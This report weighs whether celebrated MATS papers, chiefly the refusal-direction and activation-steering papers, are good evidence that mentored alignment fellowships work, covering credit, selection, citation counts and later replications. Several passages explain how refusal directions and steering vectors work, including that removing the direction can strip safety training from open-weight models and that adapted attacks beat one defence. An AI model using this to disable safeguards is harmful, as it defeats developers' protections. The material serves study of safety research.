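# Citing well-known MATS papers as evidence that mentored alignment fellowships work

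## What MATS is and how its papers are used as evidence

MATS is a research fellowship in which experienced researchers, called mentors, supervise people new to AI safety on a project for about twelve weeks. Most of the work concerns AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, though fellows also study security, governance and, since autumn 2026, biological risk. A Stanford group started the program as a small trial in late 2021, and MATS now has offices in Berkeley and London. According to its home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers had taken part by September 2026.

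Some of the fellows' papers are now well known. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found a single direction in a chat model's internal activations that controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) used steering vectors, lists of numbers added to a model's activations, to make particular behaviours more or less likely. MATS and its supporters also cite papers like these as evidence that a mentored fellowship is a good way to bring people into the field. Judging that evidence requires knowing how the program runs and what its supporters claim.

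### From one mentor to three cohorts a year

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, or SERI, announced the program in December 2021, after a six-week trial in which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger was the only mentor. The organisers had found candidates by asking the teachers of an introductory course, Cambridge AGI Safety Fundamentals, for promising participants. Those they chose worked ten paid hours a week, going through Hubinger's reading list and each rewriting and extending an existing piece of research. Hubinger then judged the results to decide who would go on to two months of original work.

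The program was then called ML Alignment Theory Scholars, and the organisers meant "theory" literally. They wanted people to reason about alignment from first principles rather than run experiments. The refusal and steering papers are both experimental, so MATS had moved well away from its founding plan within two years. The letters now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security, according to the Alignment Forum's page *SERI MATS*.

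MATS grew quickly. Alexander Berger, chief executive of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), recalls in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. He traces his organisation's support back to a $250,000 grant in 2019 for a student side project that later became MATS. The first full-scale program had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. The steering paper came from the summer 2023 cohort, which had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, and the refusal paper came from the following winter's cohort, for which MATS reported 63 fellows and 20 mentors. Cohorts have since grown to more than a hundred people, and in 2026 MATS added an autumn program, bringing the total to three cohorts a year.

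Coefficient Giving and its largest funding partner, Good Ventures, gave about $20.0 million of the $20.9 million in cash donations that MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists for 2025. How they interpret the evidence therefore matters a good deal.

### How a cohort runs

MATS selects applicants in several stages. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, everyone first submitted a general application, which consisted of their background, short written answers, the names of two referees and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants to the empirical track, which covers machine-learning experiments, then took one or two standardized assessments of their research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Those who passed applied to particular streams. A stream is a group of fellows within a cohort who share a mentor or a team of mentors.

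Mentors then read the applications to their own streams, often hold interviews or set work tests, and rank the people they would like to supervise. A matching process combines their rankings with the applicants' own to decide who gets an offer. So an applicant needs a mentor who wants to supervise them, and can't become a fellow through a general exam alone.

Most fellows then work on their own project, which they usually define with their mentor in the early weeks (MATS, 2026). A research manager on MATS's staff checks in regularly, helps with stalled projects and advises on careers or conference submissions. The two milestones are a research plan and a poster at a closing symposium. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which MATS grants based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the milestones. About three quarters of fellows continue, and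 MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program. "During MATS" can therefore mean anything from three months to well over a year.

Fellows pay nothing. For summer 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing, and free housing, food and travel.

### What MATS and its supporters claim

Much of MATS's public case for itself consists of totals. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS reported 446 fellows and more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations. An August 2026 copy of its home page, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, listed 527 researchers, more than 200 papers, and 80% of alumni working in the field. A month later, the page listed 631 researchers, more than 220 papers, over 19,000 citations, and 75% of alumni working in the field. The 75% covers everyone who finished before 2026,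 whereas MATS had applied the 80% to people who finished before 2025 in a recruiting email earlier in 2026, so the drop need not mean that anyone left the field.

MATS presents these totals to quite different audiences. Its call for the winter 2027 cohort listed them under the heading "Our track record". When MATS launched a residency in August 2026, it opened the announcement with the same totals, although the residency was for experienced researchers and had no record yet.

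The other part of the case consists of individual successes, which are sometimes explicitly attributed to the program. In its alumni profile *Nina Panickssery*, MATS writes that "as a result of MATS" Panickssery, formerly Nina Rimsky, published the steering paper. It also mentions the paper's Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading computational linguistics conference, and her job at the AI company Anthropic. In her own, more modest testimonial on the same page, she calls the program a great way to learn quickly and meet collaborators, but doesn't mention the paper.

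MATS uses the same phrase about Johannes Treutlein, who co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models* with Hubinger and now also works at Anthropic. Treutlein himself makes a smaller causal claim, describing the program as a matchmaker that helped him join Hubinger's projects, which "would have been harder to do otherwise".

MATS's research page lists many projects that "have emerged from the MATS program" and names the fellows separately from the authors. Its pages for individual papers put the fellows above the full author list and have a field for the number of citations. The refusal paper has seven authors, two of them fellows, and the steering paper has six, four of them fellows. Neither paper was among the featured research on the home page in August or September 2026, when MATS featured other work, such as a study of sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want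 to hear. Because the two papers are examples from a larger body of work, an objection to one of them would not affect most of MATS's public case.

The wording varies in strength. The statement that fellows "coauthored" 215 papers is a fact about author lists. The home page's phrase, that MATS "helped produce" them, is a claim about contribution, and "as a result of MATS" is a claim about cause. A reader who sees all three can easily take evidence for the weakest as evidence for the strongest.

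Among the program's supporters, Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's leaders, comes closest to using papers to argue for the program's worth. In an appeal for 2026 funding, he listed "impact stats" that included 446 alumni and more than 120 papers, then set out plans for larger cohorts at $40,800 per additional fellow. Presenting the number of papers as impact and then giving a cost per fellow encourages donors to conclude that more fellows would mean more such work, but Kidd does not say so explicitly, and he names no paper.

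Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team (which studies what goes on inside AI models) and co-authored the refusal paper, cites papers for a narrower purpose. In his call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, he mentions more than 30 MATS papers and 15 papers at top conferences to show that he is a practised supervisor. That is a reason for a student to apply to him, but not necessarily for a donor to fund the program. His causal claim is that the program often helps people get interpretability jobs, and he reports that seven of his former fellows now do such research at leading AI companies.

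Berger offers MATS as an example of an early grant that paid off. He cites no papers, and instead points to the program's growth, its selectiveness and the share of alumni with jobs in AI safety, some of them in companies and government institutes where they are a meaningful part of the safety staff. He also discloses that his wife joined MATS as a research manager. Open Philanthropy's earlier notice of about $1 million in grants, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, describes talks, workshops and mentorship and also cites no papers, which is unsurprising because the money went to only the second cohort.

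Alumni make the strongest claims about what would have happened without MATS, and these claims, too, are about things other than papers. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, writes in a testimonial for MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders need to know and trust one another, and that the program let future colleagues watch each other work without committing to anything. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project estimates that he learned alignment more than three times as fast as he would have alone.

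So people rarely write out the full argument that a few celebrated papers show the program's merit. MATS asserts one step of it in its alumni profiles, Kidd implies more of it, and most others mention the papers alongside the program and leave readers to connect them.

### The argument in steps

In this report, a flagship paper is a widely cited or prize-winning paper that a program names as a product of its work.

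1. Fellows wrote the flagship papers during the program.
2. The papers are important.
3. The program caused them.
4. So the program works.
5. So programs of this kind work.

Author lists and cohort records mostly settle the first claim, and the ACL prize is at least some evidence that the steering paper is important. MATS's causal role is harder to establish.

"Works" can also mean two different things. MATS says it aims to solve a "talent bottleneck", so in one sense it works if it produces researchers. In that sense, a paper matters mainly as a sign that a fellow has learned to do research, and writing it may have been good training even if someone else would soon have written the same paper. A funder may instead want to know whether the same money would have achieved more elsewhere. The flagship papers are better evidence that MATS produces researchers than that it uses money better than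 the alternatives would.

Attribution means dividing credit for a result among the people, programs and funders who contributed to it. Fellows, mentors, program staff and funders all contribute to a MATS paper, so the fact that fellows wrote it does not settle how much of it the program caused. Someone who wants to produce similar work still can't tell whether to recruit better fellows, hire the mentor or provide the same resources. Two programs can also count the same paper. MATS has featured a study of AI agents that exploit flaws in smart contracts, the code that moves money on a blockchain, as "a recent MATS and Anthropic Fellows project", and each fellowship could count it in full in its own total.

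A selection effect is a difference in outcomes that comes from who was admitted rather than from what the program did for them. A running club that takes only people who can already run ten kilometres in forty minutes will have fast members even if its coaching is useless. MATS chooses its fellows with coding tests, interviews and mentors' rankings, so a selection effect could weaken both the claim that the program caused the papers and the conclusion that it works. Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels had several good interpretability papers before they joined Nanda's stream, though by his account they say he still added a fair amount. In a later cohort, five of his eight fellows had minimal experience of interpretability and, he reports, did very well. This suggests that he doesn't just pick people who are already accomplished researchers, but it doesn't rule out selection, since a newcomer to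 interpretability may be an exceptionally able mathematician or programmer.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. Showing that fellows wrote a paper at MATS doesn't show that the program caused it, because the paper might have been written anyway. In the case of the steering paper, Hubinger might have supervised some of the same people under another arrangement, or a different group might have published the method a few months later. Treutlein's remark that joining Hubinger's projects would have been harder without MATS fits a case in between, where the work could still have happened but might have been delayed.

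Even if the earlier steps in the argument hold, generalizing from MATS to other fellowships has its own weakness. A new program can copy the stipend, shared office and twelve-week calendar within a year, but it will find it harder to recruit mentors like Hubinger or Nanda. If supervision by people like them was the main reason the flagship papers succeeded, the papers are evidence for fellowships that can recruit mentors of that standing, but rather weak evidence for others.

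## Who deserves credit for the refusal and steering papers

The steering paper had six authors, including four MATS fellows and their mentor. Work on the refusal paper began in a different program, but only the first experiments were done before it moved to MATS. Both papers build on techniques other researchers had already published. MATS's share of the credit therefore depends on what each paper added to earlier work and on who did which part.

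### How the steering method works

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of its network, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Panickssery and colleagues computed their steering vectors from these activations, working mainly with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model.

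They started from multiple-choice questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour they wanted to steer. One question, for example, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Consenting counts as corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction or modification. The method then has four steps:

1. Make two copies of each question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other ends with the opposite letter.
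2. Run the model on both copies and record its activations at the answer letter, at one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the activations for the opposite answer from those for the matching answer, and average the differences over all the questions. This average is the steering vector.
4. While the model writes a reply, multiply the vector by a chosen number and add it at that layer to the activations of every token after the user's prompt. A negative multiplier pushes the model away from the behaviour.

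In symbols, the vector for layer $L$ is

$$v_L = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D}\big[a_L(p,c_+) - a_L(p,c_-)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of questions, $p$ is the text of one question, $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the matching and opposite answer letters, and $a_L$ gives the activations at the letter.

Since the two copies differ only in their last letter, the subtraction cancels most of what the activations encode about the question's topic and wording. The activations also encode the letter, so they always fall into an "A" group and a "B" group. The team therefore plotted them to check that they also separated by behaviour, and found that they did from about a third of the way through the layers.

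The seven behaviours were coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. To score each one, the team averaged the probability that the model gave to the answer matching the behaviour across 50 questions not used to build the vector. In the 13-billion-parameter model, corrigibility scored 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted.

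A written instruction to be corrigible did nearly as well, raising the score to 0.79, and the instruction and vector together raised it to 0.93. Sycophancy scores hardly changed on these questions, and adding the sycophancy vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60. The vectors also changed the model's free-form answers, as graded by GPT-4, and did little damage to its general knowledge. The paper's main contribution was to show that one simple method works on many safety-relevant behaviours in a chat model and can add to the effect of prompting.

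### What the steering paper owes to others

The closest predecessor is Activation Addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced earlier in 2023. It computes a vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Panickssery and colleagues found that it didn't work consistently across behaviours, and Turner's team had at that point tried it only on GPT-2-XL, a much older and smaller model. Panickssery's team replaced the single pair with hundreds, to average out the noise, and added the vector throughout the reply rather than at the first token position.

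Alexander Turner is an author of both the steering paper and Activation Addition, an earlier project that the steering paper partly builds on. MATS also lists Activation Addition as one of its papers, and three of the seven authors were fellows. That helps MATS's case, since it suggests that one group of fellows built on another's work. But Activation Addition cites a 2022 paper by Nishant Subramani and colleagues for the idea of a steering vector, and MATS had barely started then.

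Other groups were working on similar methods in 2023. Kenneth Li and colleagues had used the same averaged difference to make a model more truthful, though they applied it to individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Andy Zou and colleagues had tested it as a way to locate concepts such as honesty and emotion. Sheng Liu and colleagues had steered models to reduce toxicity and change writing style, intervening at every layer instead of one.

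Most of the steering project's test questions also came from earlier work, a 2022 Anthropic study co-written by Evan Hubinger, the project's mentor. So besides supervising the project and co-writing its paper, Hubinger had helped create some of the material it used.

The six authors are Nina Panickssery, Nick Gabrieli, Julian Schulz, Meg Tong, Hubinger and Turner. MATS names the first four as fellows in its listing for the paper. In the acknowledgements, the authors thank the MATS team for supporting the project and five other people for their input, but they don't say who did which work or name a funder. There are some signs that Panickssery did the most. She is the first author, the code is in her account, and the paper cites two posts on related experiments that she had published alone that year.

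### How the refusal paper came about

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 open chat models they studied, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and concluded that current safety training is brittle. They cite the steering paper as prior work and say its refusal vector changed multiple-choice answers but not longer free-form replies. By that account, their own result went well beyond it.

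According to their contribution notes, Panickssery was the first to propose looking for a linear refusal direction, in 2023. Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso then began studying refusal with her as their mentor in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). SPAR is a part-time, remote program in which participants, many of them with no research experience, work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, according to its *Research program for AI risks*.

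In December 2023, Arditi and Obeso reported their first results in *Refusal mechanisms*. They had searched one Llama 2 model for the internal components that produce refusals and found a small set of attention heads that mattered. They considered the results too limited to fully explain refusal, but promising enough that they hoped to continue.

Arditi continued in MATS that winter in Neel Nanda's stream, together with another fellow, Aaquib Syed, and with Wes Gurnee of MIT as co-supervisor. In a preview of the paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) explain that they originally set out to find a "refusal circuit", the set of components that jointly produce a refusal. That plan soon stalled. They found the circuit's rough outlines but learned little from them, so they began looking for a direction instead.

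Nanda later commented on the preview that this was a fallback idea Arditi came up with from his partial results. Nanda already believed that most concepts correspond to single directions, so he "didn't think the paper was that big a deal". He now considers it probably one of the most influential papers he has supervised, with more than 400 citations. So the central idea didn't come from Nanda, the MATS mentor, and he didn't foresee how much it would matter. He may still have helped a great deal, through his feedback or by letting the fellows change course, but the paper is poor evidence that mentors succeed by picking ideas that turn out to be important.

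The table combines the paper's contribution notes with what its authors wrote about the two programs.

| Author | Main contributions | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Arditi | Led the project and the writing, made the central discovery, ran the experiments with Obeso | SPAR, then MATS |
| Oscar Obeso | Ran early experiments and, with Arditi, all those in the paper | SPAR |
| Aaquib Syed | Ran early tests of the direction's effects | MATS |
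| Daniel Paleka | Helped with evaluations and writing, suggested more thorough tests | None named |
| Nina Panickssery | Proposed the idea, advised the initial project | SPAR, as mentor |
| Wes Gurnee | Advised on methods and experiments, helped with writing | MATS, as co-supervisor |
| Neel Nanda | Supervised the project | MATS, as mentor |

Obeso's role complicates crediting the paper to MATS. He and Arditi jointly ran all the reported experiments, but the paper lists only Arditi and Syed as part of MATS.

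The April 2024 preview had five authors, who thanked Panickssery and Paleka for conversations and review. When the paper came out seven weeks later, both were authors too. Paleka may have done his part between the two versions, but Panickssery's listed contributions all date from the start of the project. She was thanked in April and made an author in June for the same work, which is a reason not to read too much into author counts.

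The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce long-term risks, funded Arditi and Obeso. AI Safety Support, a nonprofit, funded Arditi and Syed, probably for their time in MATS, since they were the project's two MATS fellows. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist, provided computing power and commented on a draft. The authors also thank four MATS staff members, the researcher Arthur Conmy, and the staff of the Lighthaven and London Initiative for Safe AI workspaces.

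Some of the credit the paper gets belongs to older work. Nanda often meets people who wrongly believe that it introduced steering vectors, and he admits that the team "accidentally claimed some credit" for the broader finding that concepts are often single directions. The team had tried to prevent this by adding a related work section a day after posting the preview, following a discussion in the comments, to separate their contributions from earlier work. Anyone who judges MATS by this paper's reputation may still be crediting the program with other people's ideas.

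### One paper, two programs

SPAR promotes itself through its research much as MATS does. Its site has a section headed "Selected Research" and advertises papers at ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences. Arditi and colleagues presented the refusal paper at NeurIPS in 2024, and SPAR could fairly include it because the project started at SPAR. MATS doesn't mention SPAR in its listing for the paper.

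Both programs can truthfully say that they contributed, but adding their totals together counts shared papers twice. If two programs each list 100 papers and ten appear on both lists, they have contributed to 190 papers, not 200. Shared papers also make cost estimates too low. If SPAR spent $10,000 on a paper and MATS spent $60,000 (invented figures), the paper cost $70,000 plus whatever outside funders paid. A donor who divides MATS's budget by its number of papers counts only what MATS spent.

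Employers and universities can also claim credit for the same work. The affiliations listed under the titles include Anthropic, Harvard, MIT and ETH Zürich, while MATS and SPAR appear only in the acknowledgements.

Both programs could even be right to claim the whole refusal paper as their counterfactual impact. If the project needed SPAR to start and MATS to finish, removing either one would have prevented the paper, but adding the two claims together would count the same paper twice.

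Panickssery's role strengthens MATS's claim to credit. She was a MATS fellow in the summer of 2023, a few months before Arditi and Obeso published their SPAR results under her mentorship, and refusal was one of the seven behaviours in her own MATS paper. MATS may therefore have helped the refusal project twice, first by training the person who proposed it and later by hosting the people who completed it. MATS's listing names only Syed and Arditi as alumni, so it omits the earlier connection. A program that turns newcomers into mentors could have a larger effect than its list of fellows' papers suggests.

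Arditi is now a mentor too, offering one of the 137 projects in SPAR's spring 2026 round, where several other mentors list MATS as an affiliation. But MATS has also benefited from SPAR, which gave Arditi a research topic, a collaborator and some early results before he brought the project to MATS. A count of SPAR's own papers wouldn't show that help either. If each program also claimed everything its alumni later supervised, the overlap between their totals would grow with every cohort.

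### What MATS can claim for each paper

Three claims are easy to confuse: that MATS contributed to a paper, that it was necessary for the paper, and that it deserves most of the credit. One can be true when another is false. A university library may be necessary for a history thesis without deserving most of the credit. Charles Darwin deserves great credit for the theory of natural selection, but he wasn't strictly necessary, because Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at it independently.

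MATS clearly contributed to the steering paper, since four of its fellows wrote it with their mentor and thanked MATS staff. It's unclear whether the program was necessary. So many groups were publishing similar methods in 2023 that some version of the technique would probably have appeared without MATS, but we can't infer from this whether these particular people would have written this paper. People working within MATS seem to deserve most of the credit for the paper, as opposed to the underlying idea, but the acknowledgments don't show how to divide that credit between the program and the people in it. MATS's phrase "as a result of MATS" is therefore stronger than the published evidence supports, though it could well be true.

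MATS also clearly contributed to the refusal paper at an important stage. Arditi and Obeso were still searching for components in December 2023, and Arditi had found the direction by late April, so the discovery very likely came during his time in MATS. But the project had begun without MATS, its first two researchers already wanted to continue, and they had a grant from a separate fund. Nobody has shown that they needed MATS to finish it. Arditi has the best claim to most of the credit. Of the two programs, MATS has the stronger claim to the discovery and the finished paper, and SPAR to the choice of subject and to bringing Arditi and Obeso together.

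## What a few successful papers say about a whole program

Even if MATS deserved all the credit for the steering and refusal papers, they would be two papers out of more than 200, and people who cite them already know how well they did. Picking examples because they succeeded is called selective citation. It can mislead even when every statement is true, because someone who hears only about the successes can't tell how common success is.

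### Why one famous paper is weak evidence

If the fellows in a program write 200 papers, each with a 2% chance of becoming famous, the chance that none does is $0.98^{200}$, or slightly under 2%. The program therefore has about a 98% chance of producing at least one famous paper. A better program that doubled each paper's chance to 4% would raise that to above 99.9%.

Both fellowships therefore almost certainly have at least one famous paper. A donor might start out thinking that a fellowship is equally likely to be the better or the worse kind. Learning that it has a famous paper should raise the donor's probability that it is the better kind from 50% to about 50.4%. Learning that it has at least two should raise that probability to only about 52%.

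The total number of famous papers is much more informative. The weaker fellowship would produce four on average and the better one eight, so a count of exactly eight is almost five times as likely at the better fellowship. But to interpret the count, the donor has to know that four is normal for similar researchers without the better program, and that baseline has to come from a comparison group.

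The example assumes that each paper succeeds or fails independently. But fellows share mentors and topics, so several successes may all come from one good mentor or one fashionable subject.

To its credit, MATS also publishes its less successful results. Its *Winter 2024* page, for the cohort that began in late 2023, lists 19 papers with between 2 and 449 citations. The median is 20, and four papers have only two. So outsiders can count successes and failures, but the page gives no baseline to compare them with.

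### Two good reasons to look at the best papers

One counterexample, however selectively chosen, is enough to refute the claim that newcomers need years in the field before they can do notable alignment research. The steering paper came out in December 2023, within months of the summer program, and Arditi found the refusal direction within about five months of reporting his first results. The newcomers on both papers worked with experienced researchers, so the papers prove that newcomers can do such work under good supervision. That is useful to a student deciding whether to apply or a researcher deciding whether to take on beginners. The papers don't establish how often newcomers succeed, or whether these ones needed MATS.

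The other reason is that most of the value of research may come from a few results. Suppose one program produces 199 papers worth one unit each and one worth 1,000, while another produces 200 papers worth three units each. The typical paper is better in the second program, but the first produces about twice as much value in total, so a funder who dismissed its best paper as an outlier would choose the wrong program.

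This is a good argument for looking at the best papers, but if value is so concentrated, any large group of able researchers will probably produce a few outstanding results. The funder still needs a baseline to tell whether fellows produce more of them, or better ones, than similar people elsewhere. Concentration also makes that harder to find out, because the comparison depends on a handful of papers. In the invented example, the weaker fellowship would have eight or more famous papers by luck about one time in twenty.

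### What citation totals add

A few papers can dominate a citation total even when it includes every paper. In November 2026, MATS's page for its summer 2023 cohort listed 18 papers with a total of 3,857 citations. Three of those papers had 63% of the total, and the median paper had 56 citations.

The most cited of these papers, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, presents a way to break a model's activations into parts that people can interpret. *Representation Engineering*, by Andy Zou and colleagues, tested averaged activation differences at around the same time as the steering project. Although it was a rival to the steering paper, two of its authors were MATS fellows. *The Reversal Curse* shows that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A".

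One simple correction is to divide each paper's citations equally among its authors and count only the fellows' shares.

| Paper | Citations | Authors | Authors MATS labels as fellows | Fellows' share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Autoencoders | 1,062 | 5 | 1 | 212.4 |
| Representation Engineering | 924 | 21 | 2 | 88.0 |
| The Reversal Curse | 461 | 7 | 4 | 263.4 |
| Total | 2,447 | | | 563.8 |

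The total falls from 2,447 to about 564, and *The Reversal Curse* moves from third place to first. The same adjustment across all 18 papers reduces 3,857 citations to about 938. A benchmark of hazardous knowledge loses the largest percentage. It has 390 citations and 57 authors, one of whom MATS labels as a fellow, so the fellow's share is about seven citations.

Equal shares are also a crude measure of each person's contribution. Hoagy Cunningham, the fellow on the sparse autoencoder paper, is its first author but gets only an equal fifth. On the refusal paper, Arditi led the project and Syed ran early tests, yet each would get a seventh.

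The result also depends on who counts as a fellow. MATS lists the refusal paper with 389 citations, of which the two authors it labels as fellows would get about 111. But Panickssery had been a fellow the previous summer, and MATS labels Obeso as a fellow on a later paper about hallucination. Including them doubles the share to 222. Some fellows might also have done the same work elsewhere, so their share isn't the program's share. The calculation shows why MATS shouldn't get credit for all 2,447 citations, but 564 is no better an estimate of what MATS achieved.

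MATS lists the steering paper, with 671 citations, on its *Winter 2023* page, although it places Panickssery in the next cohort, summer 2023. The refusal paper is on the summer 2024 page rather than the page for the winter when Arditi was working on it. Anyone who used these pages to compare cohorts would probably assign both flagship papers to the wrong cohort.

Another problem with program-wide totals is that old papers keep collecting citations. By late November 2026, MATS was reporting more than 215 papers and 17,000 citations. That was about 40% more papers and more than twice as many citations as it had reported in its call for summer 2026 applicants, so much of the increase in citations probably came from work that fellows had already finished.

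MATS also reports an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 of its papers have at least 59 citations each. This is better evidence than the citation total, because one or two heavily cited papers can barely change it. More than a quarter of MATS's papers have reached that level, so its record doesn't depend on two lucky successes. But the h-index doesn't show how many authors were fellows, and it too needs a baseline.

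### How the steering paper has held up

Citations measure attention, including attention from researchers who find problems. Every study that tests the steering or refusal paper adds to its citation count.

Panickssery and colleagues mostly reported averages over many questions, which can rise even while many individual answers get worse. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked at the individual answers. They computed steering vectors for 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, using 250 multiple-choice questions per behaviour and testing on 500 others. They also tried seven ways of writing the prompts used to compute the vectors.

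All seven worked on average, but on about a third of the test questions, the vector made the model less likely to give the intended answer. That proportion ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others. At 50%, the vector is as likely to move the model away from the intended answer on a given question as towards it.

They also found a likely reason in the activation differences that the method averages. Steering was stronger and more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. When they were scattered, the average was a poor guide to any particular question. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a longer thesis on the same model and behaviours, concludes that one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents in a more complicated way. The thesis shares its data with the earlier study, so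 it isn't an independent confirmation. Both studies used only multiple-choice questions and one model from 2023.

The method may work less well on larger models. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested it on refusal questions in three sizes of Llama 2 in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, a paper accepted by a workshop at ICML 2025. Their fitted curve gives a maximum effect of about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion and 0.08 for the 70-billion. However, a curve with three adjustable numbers can usually pass through any three points, so this one is weak evidence about models of other sizes. One of the six authors lists MATS as an affiliation, so at least one person connected to the program has helped test its best-known method.

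### Does refusal depend on a single direction?

Later work on refusal supports the refusal paper's practical result more than the claim in its title. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) made an early correction in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, a study of ten models. Removing a direction sets the model's activations along it to zero, but zero needn't correspond to ordinary, non-refusing behaviour. In one model with a different architecture, removing the direction produced gibberish. Using the average activations on harmless prompts as the baseline, instead of zero, fixed this.

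In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) then searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They found "concept cones" with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. A cone contains every direction made by adding positive amounts of a few basic directions. There are infinitely many of these, so the direction that Arditi and colleagues found is one of many that work.

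In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether models refuse different kinds of request in the same way. They used 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions with missing information and tasks the model can't do. For each set, they computed a direction in each of three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the Gemma model, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly different.

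Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. At the strength Joad and colleagues chose for Gemma, each one made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. One led it to stress that it wasn't human, and another produced short expressions of confusion. When the direction for safety refusals was removed, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities. Joad and colleagues conclude that different refusals share a common core and that particular kinds have further components.

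Detecting harm may also be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found different directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model can apparently still detect that a request is harmful after someone has suppressed its refusal.

The phrase "a single direction" described a working method of control well, but it didn't fully explain what happens inside the model. This is fairly normal for an influential paper, and prompting so much further research is itself an achievement. But a donor who reads the titles as settled facts about how models work, or who thinks steering vectors are a dependable safety tool, will overestimate what the fellows achieved.

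### Safety value and misuse

A paper can be correct and widely cited without making AI safer. The refusal paper clearly warned developers that their safety training was brittle, but the same knowledge can help people remove safeguards from models whose weights are public. Joad and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own work, and add that such interventions are too crude to serve as principled safety mechanisms.

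Researchers have also used the finding to build defences. In September 2026, MATS listed one such defence, by the fellow Aashiq Muhamed and two co-authors, which misleads attackers about where the refusal direction is. It kept the standard attack's success rate below 10% in six model families, though attacks adapted to the defence succeeded up to 65% of the time on one model.

A citation from a paper on attacks counts the same as one from a paper on defences. Someone who thought that publishing the refusal result did more harm than good could accept every citation figure and still count the paper against the program. Settling whether it did more harm would require evidence about what developers and attackers did differently because of the paper.

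### From the 2023 cohorts to MATS in 2026

The well-known papers came from a smaller and rather different program. The table's figures for the two later cohorts come from MATS's *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*. The 2026 figure is the planned size.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
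| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows. Each fellow may now get more attention, or many of the mentors may be less experienced than the original fifteen, and we can't tell which from 2023 papers.

MATS has also changed the support it gives fellows. It introduced research managers in the winter 2023–24 cohort, so the steering paper isn't evidence that they help. The extension lasted four months in summer 2023 and now lasts 6 to 12 months, so fellows have more time to finish papers.

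The research has also changed. According to MATS, 52% of presentations featured interpretability in the winter cohort that produced the refusal paper. Recent fellows have studied whether AI hiring assistants obey employment law and how to detect secret training runs from a data centre's power use. In autumn 2026, MATS added tracks for biosecurity and for founding organisations. A successful founder may never write a paper, and a well-cited paper on model activations is weak evidence that MATS trains founders well.

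Nanda is still a mentor and has worked with about 60 fellows, so the refusal paper is more relevant to his stream than to most others. But the work has changed even in his stream, where projects no longer have to examine a model's internals and can consist of reading and editing its written reasoning.

This problem will remain as newer papers become famous. Citations take years to build up, so the cohorts with the clearest records will always be old ones. Three of the six papers that MATS lists first on its research page date from 2023.

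### Other fellowships

How well the results transfer to other fellowships depends partly on how much particular senior researchers contributed to them. In machine learning, the last author is usually the senior one. Owain Evans or Neel Nanda is the last author on nine of the 18 papers on the summer 2023 page, which suggests that a few people strongly influenced how much the cohort published. But the three most cited papers have three different last authors, and neither Evans nor Nanda is the last author on either of the top two. So the cohort's biggest successes didn't depend on one exceptional supervisor, though they may have depended on having several.

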